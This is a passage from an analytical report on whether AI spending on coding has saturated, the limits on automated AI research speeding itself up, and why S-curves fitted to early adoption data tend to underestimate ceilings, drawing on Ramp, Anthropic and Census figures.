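| 10 times as much | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.7, even unlimited AI labor can make research at most about five times as fast. If experiments counted for 80% of the total instead of half, the limit would be about 1.7 times. Epoch AI concludes that at this elasticity a software feedback loop would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

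Epoch AI also notes that, of the fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, at three to four times a year each, which suggests that the two are linked. It adds that researchers have been automating their programming for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI tools, and science hasn't sped up dramatically. But people still had to do the rest of the work, so this history doesn't show what would happen if AI did all of it.

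Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments, K rises along with L and the limit moves up. They add that although each new model can take months to train, a company can use efficiency gains to shorten the training run instead of enlarging the model. Lifland argues that a company with a vast AI workforce could also choose research that needs fewer experiments.

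These replies are reasonable, but cheaper experiments help less if researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, because each larger generation would use up the savings. No one has good data on how often small experiments are enough, and the answer could determine which side is right.

Still, assuming a fixed supply of chips is too pessimistic, because companies are buying more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. The cash would cover about a sixth of the commitments, so the company needs revenue or new investment for the rest. This complicates the pause view, because a long pause in coding revenue could leave AI companies with less computing power for the research that is supposed to end the pause.

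People may also limit the pace on purpose. Hunt reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision, even if this becomes technically possible. If supervision took a tenth of the time needed to develop each new model and AI couldn't speed it up, research could go at most ten times as fast.

### Weak research judgement

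Coding agents can produce more experiments than a company has the chips to run, so someone has to choose among them. If AI is bad at choosing, research could hit a bottleneck like the one Chen and Stratton found in code review.

Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A gain of 13 points in five months is fast, and an AI that chooses well at difficult points can help a researcher even if it can't run a project alone.

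But a research session tests short-range judgement. A team may not learn for months whether it chose the right direction for the next year, which leaves few examples to train on and no quick way to check an answer. The Economist saw the same disadvantages in customer service and contract negotiation. Research taste may therefore improve more slowly than coding did, which is why the AI Futures model gives it a separate stage.

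Redwood Research expects a considerable speed-up in engineering before AI has much effect on the overall rate of AI progress. It also expects a much larger acceleration once AI is more capable. If so, a modest speed-up in 2026 isn't strong evidence against the feedback loop.

### Broad automation instead of research

Epoch AI mainly argues that an AI that could do any job would add far more value in ordinary work than in research, and that AI companies would earn most of their revenue there. R&D explains only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988, or about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on other labor as on R&D labor.

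Epoch AI also expects much of that ordinary work to be automated first. It listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples, operating equipment and directing studies. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI can do all 14 tasks, it will already be able to do many jobs that are more routine.

A medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, however, because an AI researcher's experiments run on computers. The evidence from 2026 also points the other way so far. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work in August, when most American businesses were not yet using AI. But Epoch AI's prediction concerns complete automation, and leading a quarter of the work is far from that.

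R&D's small share of past growth is also a weak objection to the moving-ceiling argument. AI research could bring in little revenue directly and still matter greatly if it raises what every other sector would pay for AI. Even if Epoch AI is right that the money will come from broad automation, automated AI research could be what makes that automation possible.

The deeper disagreement is over what raises AI's capability. Epoch AI expects progress over the coming years to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure, which companies must fund with revenue or investment. If so, ceilings would rise more slowly whenever adoption stalled and investors pulled back, so saturation in coding could prolong itself. But if software research can run on the chips that companies already own, as Eth and Davidson think plausible, ceilings could keep rising even if spending fell.

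## Has AI spending on coding levelled off?

Spending on AI for coding stopped growing at its spring pace in August 2026, and engineering teams on Ramp now spend less than they did at the summer peak. But they use more AI than before, and Anthropic's revenue growth picked up again in October. Whether this counts as saturation depends on why spending slowed. AI companies may have few developers left to win, or prices may have fallen about as fast as use has grown. Rivals may have taken customers, AI companies may have run short of computing capacity, or customers may have been on holiday.

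### The record in 2026

According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, the average business's monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, equivalent to about 24% growth a month. Doubts about this spending also grew. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the company's rising spending on Claude with more value for its customers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering a "sticker shock" phase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

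Anthropic's revenue kept rising, but more slowly, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the growth at about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), the company added $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, the first time its quarterly gain had shrunk.

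The slowdown looks sharper in monthly figures. In mid-October, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) used leaked figures to estimate that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September. Anthropic had not given investors a run rate for September, which Blodget took as a sign that the number was unimpressive.

Anthropic has since reported a revenue run rate of about $81 billion on October 31, in a November 10 filing covered by Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Ehsan calculates that the rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. The table adds the earlier figures that SaaStr cites.

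| Month | Run rate | Added per month since the previous figure | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $47 billion | – | – |
| July | $65 billion | $9 billion | 18% |
| September | $71 billion | $3 billion | 5% |
| October | $81 billion | $10 billion | 14% |

The September estimate seems sound. Dividing the run rates by twelve gives revenue of about $5.4 billion in July and $5.9 billion in September. If August was halfway between them, the three months add up to $17.0 billion, which matches the revenue Anthropic reported for the quarter.

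So Blodget was right about August and September, but the slowdown didn't last. October's jump is less certain, because Anthropic multiplies the latest 28 days of usage fees by 13, so one strong month raises the whole figure. Anthropic also warns in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Growth averaged about 8% a month from July to October, less than half the pace from May to July.

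Ramp's heaviest spenders followed a similar path. Monthly AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 13%, from $9,873 in July to $8,568 in August, then rose to $9,568 in September and about $10,200 in October. The October figure is a record, but it is only 3% above July's, and Ramp has revised these numbers by much more than that, having first put July at $7,400.

Total AI spending on Ramp also reached a new peak in October, up 1.65% from September. That is about 22% a year, which is very slow for an industry whose customers had recently been raising their spending by that much every month.

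In October, Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens than in September, while Anthropic's own run rate rose 14%. Ramp covers only American businesses, whereas Anthropic also sells to consumers and to businesses abroad. Payments can also lag behind use, since a firm may pay October's invoice in November. Anthropic's figure is the better guide to its own growth, but Ramp's is more useful for comparing departments.

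### Separating price from quantity

Spending is price times quantity, so it can stay flat while customers get much more for their money. The average token price on Ramp fell 21% in about a month as AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures applied to the same purchases, token use changed by a factor of

1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.287

or a rise of roughly 29%.

A price cut lowers total spending only if use rises less than proportionally. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. If ε is constant and the price is multiplied by r (0.79 for a 21% cut), use is multiplied by r^(−ε) and spending by r^(1−ε).

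| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| 1.0 | +26.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +42.4% | +12.5% |

October's figures imply an elasticity of about 1.07, so customers seem to have responded slightly more than proportionally to the price cut. But this calculation counts all the growth in use as a response to the price cut, including growth from new users and better models. If use would have grown 10% at the old prices, the elasticity falls to about 0.67.

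Cheaper tokens held down October spending if it would otherwise have risen by more than 1.65%. That seems likely given how fast spending was growing before the summer, though nobody can observe what customers would have done at the old prices.

Anthropic's accounts give a more direct estimate of the effect of lower prices. The company says price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue rose by $1.44 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, so lower prices could explain about two fifths of the slowdown. The true effect was probably smaller, because lower prices also attract extra use.

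A further saving came from Anthropic's newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, which costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to the company's prospectus (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switched would have to give Claude two thirds more work to keep its bill the same. SaaStr suggests this as a reason for the stall among heavy spenders, but it can explain the stall only among customers who had already switched.

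Average prices also fall when customers choose cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price. Suppose half of a firm's tokens come from a model that costs $1.20 per million and half from one that costs $0.20, for an average of $0.70. If the firm moves a tenth of its tokens to the cheaper model, the average drops 14%, to $0.60.

Fortune (2026), using Ramp's data, reported that the share of use going to the most capable models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some customers had decided that the best model wasn't worth the extra money for some of their work. That is closer to a ceiling on spending than a price cut is, because the customers chose to spend less.

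The token data come from a small sample. *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Ramp developed its tracking product with more than 1,300 businesses, which managed over 100 trillion tokens a month. Even at March's peak price of $1.15 per million, those tokens would cost about $1.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's run rate alone. Ramp says the product's users are not representative of all AI spending on its platform, although the results point in the same direction.

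Falling prices are still the best-supported explanation for weak AI spending by engineering teams, since Kharazian finds that these teams are using more AI while their spending falters. The size of the effect is uncertain. Agents that reread their work at every step can also use more tokens without doing more for the customer. A 29% rise in tokens may therefore reflect a much smaller rise in finished work.

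### Rivals and cheaper models

Competition explains Anthropic's growth better than it explains total spending. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because its models were weaker in practice than its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, data retention rules made Fable less attractive, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's figures support that.

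Ramp's adoption figures fit this account. In September the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose 1.1 percentage points, while Anthropic's share rose only 0.2 points. In October OpenAI's share was flat and Anthropic's rose 1.1 points, to 44.8%. Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% in late September to 60.5% in late October, with most of the gain coming from OpenAI's share.

But the August dip among Ramp's top 1% was in their total spending on AI products, so switching from Claude to an OpenAI model could explain it only if the switch lowered firms' bills.

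Switching to much cheaper models could reduce AI spending. Blodget suggests that companies may be using Chinese models for some of their work. In Ramp's token data, the Chinese company DeepSeek had only 0.2% of volume in late October. That figure excludes Chinese models that American firms run on other companies' servers, but 6.1% of AI-using businesses paid a platform that provides such models in July, up just 0.2 points from June. Few customers seem to have left the big American companies entirely.

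Cheaper rivals may matter more because they force the leaders to cut prices. In October, Anthropic priced Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, 90% lower to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, reports that another cheaper rival, Jev, gained a percentage point of adoption on Ramp within a month of its release. TypeSafe AI designed Jev to do specific business tasks with few tokens.

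SpaceXAI may add to the pressure. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose 2.2 points to 6.3% in October, partly because of a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. But SpaceXAI had only about 2% of token spending, so it has taken little money from the other two so far.

### Computing capacity and summer holidays

Blodget also says Anthropic may have been unable to keep up with demand. In that case, a chip shortage would explain the slowdown, and revenue would recover as more chips arrived.

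Anthropic was short of cheap computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought about $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter, equal to 29% of its revenue. Anthropic says this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

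Demand was probably strong, since Anthropic is unlikely to have paid a premium for chips it expected to leave idle. But it did buy the capacity, and it cut prices in the same quarter, which is unusual for a seller with more customers than it can serve. The shortage seems to have hurt profits more than sales. The price cuts don't completely rule out a shortage, because a model that uses less computing per task lets a company charge less and serve more people.

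Summer holidays are harder to rule out as an explanation. Stevens found that business token use follows the working week, so it should also fall when people go on holiday.

SaaStr tested whether summer holidays could explain the slowdown. Anthropic would have needed another $1.44 billion, about 8% of third-quarter revenue, to match the second quarter's gain. The December holidays lowered use by about 20% for two weeks, or roughly 3% of a quarter's use. The summer effect would have had to be more than two and a half times as large to account for the shortfall.

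That comparison may slightly understate the effect of summer holidays. Sunday's share of token use fell between late 2025 and the summer, so AI use now depends more on office hours, and a holiday might reduce it more than Christmas did. Summer holidays also last longer than Christmas, especially in Europe. Holidays still probably explain less than half of the shortfall.

The timing only partly fits a seasonal explanation. Ramp's top 1% of firms cut spending in August and raised it in September, as expected if the dip was seasonal. But Anthropic's revenue grew only about 5% in September, when staff were back at work. The top firms' recovery therefore looks seasonal, while Anthropic's slow September probably had more to do with its models and prices.

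### Few new developers, but room for heavier use

Most developers already use AI. Google's 2025 DORA survey found that about 90% of technology professionals used it at work, so adoption in coding cannot spread much further. Ramp's figures for the information sector, which includes software companies, also look nearly flat. The share of firms paying for AI was 80.0% in August 2026 and 79.9% in September. In September, the share rose 1.6 points in retail and 1.9 points in construction, from much lower levels.

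Some employees still use AI much more heavily than others. Anthropic says that Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spend roughly 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month each. If ten more of a firm's Claude Code users became equally heavy users, its monthly bill could rise by almost $15,000 without any new users.

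The main uncertainty is whether the other 95 will follow. The heaviest users may have learned sooner how to direct several agents, in which case their colleagues can catch up. Or they may have jobs with an unusual amount of code to write, such as moving a large system to a new programming language, in which case most of their colleagues will never use as much.

Anthropic's customer numbers give some support to the first possibility. In a year, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose about 12.5-fold, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, while quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold. Revenue seems to have grown mainly because more firms became heavy users, and much less because each heavy user paid more. That growth can continue as long as there are more firms to convert, even if existing heavy users have stopped spending more.

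Percentage growth on a logistic curve always falls, so a jump in monthly growth from 5% to 14% is inconsistent with a steady approach to a fixed ceiling. Something else must have changed in October, or temporary obstacles went away.

But Anthropic's growth has slowed over a longer period. Its revenue grew by about 35% a month between the first and second quarters, and its run rate grew by 18% a month from May to July and 8% a month from July to October. Growth would slow like this if revenue followed a logistic curve, but also if Anthropic kept adding similar amounts of revenue, since each addition would be a smaller percentage of a larger total. The monthly addition to run rate also fell, from $9 billion before July to about $5 billion after it, though price cuts account for some of that drop.

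SaaStr attributes most of the leading AI companies' revenue to a few hundred firms with "agents running around the clock." But Sunday's share of token use has fallen, which is evidence against that description.

Developers have to supervise AI's work on code, so their attention may limit how deeply they use it. But token volume rose 37% in four weeks among the businesses Ramp tracks, so usage there doesn't appear to have reached such a limit.

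Having few developers left to adopt AI can therefore explain why the number of adopters in coding is flat, but not why spending stalled so suddenly after July. Lower prices, a weak quarter for Anthropic's models and, to a lesser extent, the holidays fit the timing better. Saturation may still be slowing growth. Its effect would be easier to see after several more months without price cuts or major releases, but such a period is unlikely.

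### Growth in customer support

Customer support is the clearest candidate to replace coding. In June, support and customer success teams accounted for 0.8% of the spending Ramp can sort by department. By October their share was 13.3%, having roughly doubled every month. Three more doublings would take it past 100%, so that pace has to end soon.

Engineering's share was 72% in October. A falling share is weak evidence that engineers are spending less, because growth in one department lowers every other department's share. If support's spending had grown since June and no other department's had changed, engineering's share would have dropped from about 82% to 72%.

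Kharazian reports that spending by engineering teams has fallen from its summer highs. Total AI spending on Ramp still reached a record in October, so other teams have more than made up for the drop. This small handoff among Ramp's customers has restored the level of spending, but growth of 1.65% a month is far below the near-doubling each year that The Economist's revenue target requires.

Kharazian suggests that support teams may be using AI models to run customer service chatbots. If so, their AI use should depend less on the working week than engineers' does, because customers also need help on Sundays. Sunday's share of token use was only 6.3% in the third quarter, when support was already growing quickly. The chatbots may have used too few tokens to affect the total, or they may mostly serve business customers who write in during office hours. A higher Sunday share in the fourth quarter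 would be good evidence that AI use in support no longer depends on employees' hours.

The jump could also come from a few large companies. Ramp has only just begun to publish spending by department, and support started from such a low base that a handful of big chatbot projects might move it by several points. The figure would be more convincing if the number of firms with support spending had grown too.

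### Law, finance and office work

Legal AI is growing quickly but is still small. In October alone, Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate, ten times the annual recurring revenue of the three legal AI sellers that The Economist counted. Counting lawyers' use of general chatbots would narrow the gap, but probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

On Ramp, 73.7% of finance and insurance firms paid for AI in September, only about six percentage points fewer than in the information sector. Most of the remaining growth in finance would therefore have to come from existing adopters spending more. Kharazian attributes recent growth in spending to support departments and, to a modest extent, executive teams, which suggests that legal and finance departments have not yet added much.

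Image and video models could also raise spending, because they cost more to use than text or coding models. Higgsfield AI and Runway, which sell such models, were among the fastest-growing software companies on Ramp in the autumn. Kharazian says businesses use these models mostly for social media marketing and advertising. Construction and manufacturing would be a much larger market, but he sees only early signs of wider use there.

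Anthropic's own agent for office work, Claude Cowork, reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026 and says that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point." That is encouraging for the handoff view, since Claude Code's run rate passed $2.5 billion within a year of its first preview.

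The comparison is skewed in Cowork's favour, however, because Claude Code started in February 2025, when Anthropic had far fewer customers, while Cowork could reach a much larger audience from its first day. Fast adoption is also a poor guide to revenue if each user pays little. Office workers bring in less than $75 a month each, so it takes more than 20 of them to match the revenue from one of the heaviest Claude Code users.

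There are many more office workers than programmers, so a ratio of 20 to one is not impossible. It would be easier to reach if office workers started handing over whole tasks, as many programmers have, because an agent that works through a spreadsheet for an hour uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question about it. Anthropic began merging Cowork with its Claude.ai chat service in September, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell how many people use Claude as an agent and how many only ask it questions.

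## Can a ceiling be estimated before the curve bends?

Coding may be close to its ceiling, and most other sectors are at an earlier stage. A diffusion curve may fit a sector's existing data very well and still give the wrong ceiling, because data from before the inflection point contain a lot of information about how fast adoption is growing but very little about where it will stop.

### Two curves that start out alike

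Suppose spending on AI in some sector follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of k = 1 per year. In one scenario the ceiling is $100 billion a year and the inflection point comes at year 0. In the other the ceiling is $1,000 billion a year and the inflection point comes 2.3 years later.

| Year | Spending if the ceiling is $100 billion | Spending if the ceiling is $1,000 billion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
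| −4 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 2% |
| −3 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5% |
| −2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12% |
| −1 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 32% |
| 0 | 50.0 | 91.1 | 82% |
| 2 | 88.1 | 425.6 | 383% |

At year −3, the lower ceiling has reduced the growth rate by about 5% and the higher one by about 0.5%. Only that small difference distinguishes the two ceilings, which differ tenfold. A year later the gap in spending is only 12%, and errors in real data can easily exceed that. For example, Ramp later revised its August 2026 figure for the heaviest spenders by 19%.

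The comparison also assumes that the forecaster knows k. If k is unknown, a slightly lower k can hide most of the gap. A curve with a ceiling of $1,000 billion and k = 0.95 can match the $100 billion curve at years −4 and −2 and come within about 2% of it at year −3. At year −1 the gap is 13% instead of 32%.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling of an S-curve is generally hard to estimate from early data. Every S-curve combines a growth term with a damping term that slows growth near the ceiling. Early observations can be used to estimate the growth term but barely depend on the damping term, and the reverse is true after the inflection point.

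Sandberg and colleagues construct a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Even unlimited error-free data from below that point could not distinguish one ceiling from another.

Early data may also come mostly from people who don't represent the whole population. In one of their simulations, an infection spreads through two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. Two versions with very different levels of immunity and incubation periods produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Most AI spending similarly comes from engineering teams, so a curve fitted to the total mainly describes engineers and is a poor guide to the ceiling for lawyers or nurses.

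The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose the number of new adopters peaks when 20% of firms use AI. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, so it implies a ceiling of 40%. A Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, so it implies a ceiling of about 54%.

### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

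Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, investigated why the fitted ceiling in published Bass estimates was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed.

They refitted the model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose 10%, the fitted ceiling rose about 5%, q fell about 10% and p rose about 15%. If that pattern held, the fitted ceiling would rise about 40% each time adoption doubled.

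Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from a Bass model whose parameters they knew. The estimates drifted about as much as in the real data, even though the model was exactly right. In conditions typical of marketing, the usual fitting method could put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of data points and how far adoption still was from its ceiling. In an analysis of six innovations, making the model more flexible by adding parameters increased the drift.

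Fitted ceilings can also fall as data arrive, as they did in Bemmaor and Lee's more varied populations. Always raising the estimates would therefore sometimes make them less accurate.

With only early data, the errors can be much larger than 20%. In simulations of logistic growth, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that early and middle data left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. Sandberg and colleagues note that early fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so these fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice today's level, whatever the true ceiling is. They cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. When they wrote, a little over a year later, recorded cases were at least ten times that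 number.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also describes the tendency of a fitted S-curve to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, which noisier data make worse.

Solar power provides a practical example. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to home solar installations and found a ceiling of 118,600, only 6% above the 112,086 already installed. That estimate could be correct, but a biased fit would also put the ceiling close to the current total. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) compared countries and could estimate the ceiling adequately only for Germany. In another case, it dismissed an estimate of about 3 gigawatts as meaningless because it was very close to the latest observation and half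 the minimum target for installations.

### The minimum amount of data

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, calculated the smallest error that any unbiased method could achieve. They assumed that the Bass model was exactly right, that the forecaster knew when each adoption happened, and that only the ceiling N was unknown. After m adoptions, while m is still small compared with N, their formula implies a standard error in the ceiling of at least about

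√3 · N / m^1.5

as a share of the ceiling. The error stays large until m reaches roughly N^(2/3). In a market of one million firms, that is 10,000 adopters, or 1% of the total. At that point the standard error is still about 170% of the ceiling, but with 50,000 adopters it could be as low as 15%.

Adoption reaches 1% of its ceiling late in the process. If it starts with one firm and spreads by imitation at k = 1 a year, it takes about 9.2 years to reach 10,000 firms, which is 1% of a ceiling of one million, and 13.8 years to reach the peak in new adoptions. The forecaster has to wait two thirds of the time to the peak.

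Real forecasts do much worse than this minimum. Baek and colleagues fitted a related model to American flu seasons. About half of the fits made two thirds of the way to the peak misjudged the peak number of infections by more than 50%, and about 40% of the fits made at the peak still did.

The ceiling on breadth is hard to estimate mainly because surveys don't record each adoption, their questions change, and the ceiling itself can move. The number of adopters is no longer the main obstacle, since about a quarter of American businesses already use AI.

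### Two plateaus that did not last

Two readings of AI data from 2025 show how easily a flat stretch can pass for a ceiling.

*New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the share of businesses paying for AI on Ramp seemed to have levelled off at 41% in May, after about ten months of growth. By October 2026 the share was 56.8%. Raising the 41% to correct for the 20% bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien found would have given a ceiling of only 51%.

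Part of the rise could come from new customers, since the index covered about 30,000 companies in 2025 and now covers more than 85,000. But new customers are unlikely to explain all of it. If the original 30,000 had stayed at 41%, about 65% of the newer companies would have to be paying for AI to account for the rise.

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on Census Bureau data. According to Willison, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI peaked at around 14% that July, then fell to about 12%. Willison updated the chart in November 2026. Under a broader survey question, the share for the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

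Because the question changed, the 2026 figures don't strictly disprove the decline. Large firms may have cut back on the uses the old question covered. But the rise of about 11 points between February and October was measured with the same wording throughout, so large firms were not cutting back on AI in general.

### Changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. A manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. On November 17 the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which covers the advertisements too.

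Fitting a curve across that change would make the new wording look like very fast diffusion. For the largest firms, the rise from 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026 implies a k of about 2.7 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The rise from February to October, all measured with the new wording, implies a k of about 0.7.

The question changed again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau also replaced its short list of examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with a longer one that includes marketing, coding and customer service.

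The two October changes could push answers in opposite directions. Some owners may answer no because they don't think of a chatbot as super intelligence, while others may see their own use in the new examples and answer yes for the first time. The national rate hardly moved in the first two rounds, which is reassuring, but the two effects could have canceled out.

Forecasters should therefore fit each wording separately. This leaves only eleven months of data under the wording used from November 2025 to October 2026, and very little under the new one. Six-round averages, like those in Willison's chart, will mix the two wordings until about January 2027.

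### Diffusion curves fitted to AI

Many published AI curves have a ceiling that their creators chose. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which models how well an economy copes with rapid AI adoption, sets its logistic curve to end at 100%. The ceilings of Barr's three waves add up to 10 because the scale stops at 10. Roman and Bertolotti simulated a network of ten identical technologies to see whether the general pattern resembled the history of computing, so their results don't include an estimate of AI's ceiling.

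Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, used logistic curves to project how exposed 236 occupations in five American regions are to AI agents. They set the ceiling at 92% for the San Francisco Bay Area, 85% for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 78% for New York. They based these ceilings on each region's mix of industries, not on a curve fitted to adoption data.

They also chose the growth rate, k, from a very wide range. Job postings on the website Indeed implied a k of about 0.14, McKinsey's survey of companies implied 0.25, and a projection by the research firm Gartner implied about 2.1. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take 31 years at the lowest of these rates and two years at the highest. Gupta and Kumar used 0.85 for the Bay Area.

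The study tested how much the choice of k matters by calculating the share of Bay Area occupations that would pass its threshold for moderate risk by 2027. The share was 2.5% with a k of 0.40, 70.8% with 0.85 and 87.3% with 1.20. The order of the regions did not change. The study therefore supports a claim about which regions come first, but not one about dates or ceilings. Nobody can yet check its forecasts for 2027 and 2030.

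Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, did compare several curves on the same data. Their own curve adds a burst of novelty that fades to a useful core that grows towards a ceiling:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

Here N₀ is the size of the initial burst, α is how fast it fades, U is the ceiling on lasting use and β is how fast use approaches it. This curve can dip before it recovers, whereas logistic and Bass curves only rise.

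Much of the evidence is synthetic. The real data come from an unnamed Fortune 500 company that gave an AI document tool to 1,200 employees for 18 months. The two-part curve had a typical error of 0.41, compared with 1.76 for the logistic curve and 1.84 for the Bass curve. Weekly use at the company dipped and then recovered, so any curve that can dip would have had an advantage, and the closer fit doesn't show that the estimated ceiling is right.

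The published numbers are also inconsistent. The study reports a low point at about week 18, but its own formula and estimates (N₀ = 22.5, α = 0.045, U = 33.2 and β = 0.028) put it at about week 5, with almost no dip. The company's data were not published with the code, so outsiders cannot find the source of the error. Alpay and Alpay also didn't test their curve on data that wasn't used to fit it.

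*La adopcion de las tecnologias IA por las empresas de la UE* (2026) estimated diffusion models for AI use by firms across the European Union. Its projections range from near-saturation in advanced economies to much lower rates in lagging countries. They hold under what the paper calls "reasonable assumptions", so the projected gaps are scenarios rather than measured ceilings.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted Gompertz curves to several technologies and found that language models had the highest growth rate. Early data can show how fast adoption is growing, but the growth rate is not evidence about the ceiling.

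Wang, Yi and Harting (2026) point out in *The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI* that individuals adopt AI much faster than organisations do, and they extend the Bass model to allow for different types of adopter. This seems a better starting point than a single curve for everyone. But more types mean more parameters to estimate, and Van den Bulte and Lilien's results suggest that this could make early estimates less stable.

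### What narrows the range

Information from outside the curve helps most in estimating a ceiling. Because an adoption share cannot pass 100%, the ceiling is at most 1.8 times the current 56.8% for Ramp's customers and four times the Census figure of 25.0%. Depth of adoption has no such limit, so its ceiling is much harder to estimate.

*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) had too little adoption data to fit a curve, so it used the number of new vehicle registrations as the limit on sales. To estimate a sector's limit for AI adoption, a forecaster could count the workers and tasks that AI could help with.

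Knowing one parameter also makes the others easier to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test favors both methods because the researchers assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value.

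In the flu data, Baek and colleagues found that almost 90% of fits made two thirds of the way to the peak came within 50% of the true peak when the ceiling was known, compared with about half without it. But they took the ceiling from the finished season, so a forecaster could not have known it in advance.

Pooling data from several groups is more practical. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated ceilings in regions where new infections had already fallen well below their peak, then used regional characteristics to predict ceilings elsewhere. Early in the outbreak, this gave much better forecasts than fitting each region by itself.

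The same method would be risky for AI today. Coding is the only sector that might be past its peak growth, and one sector is not enough to learn how ceilings vary with a sector's characteristics. A fall in spending is also an unreliable sign of a peak, because sales of household products usually dipped and then rose past their old peak.

Forecasters should also report a range of ceilings instead of a single estimate. The Census Bureau's national AI adoption rate was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% about 50 weeks later. Logistic curves with very different ceilings pass through both points exactly.

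| Assumed ceiling | Implied k per year | AI use in mid-October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 35% |

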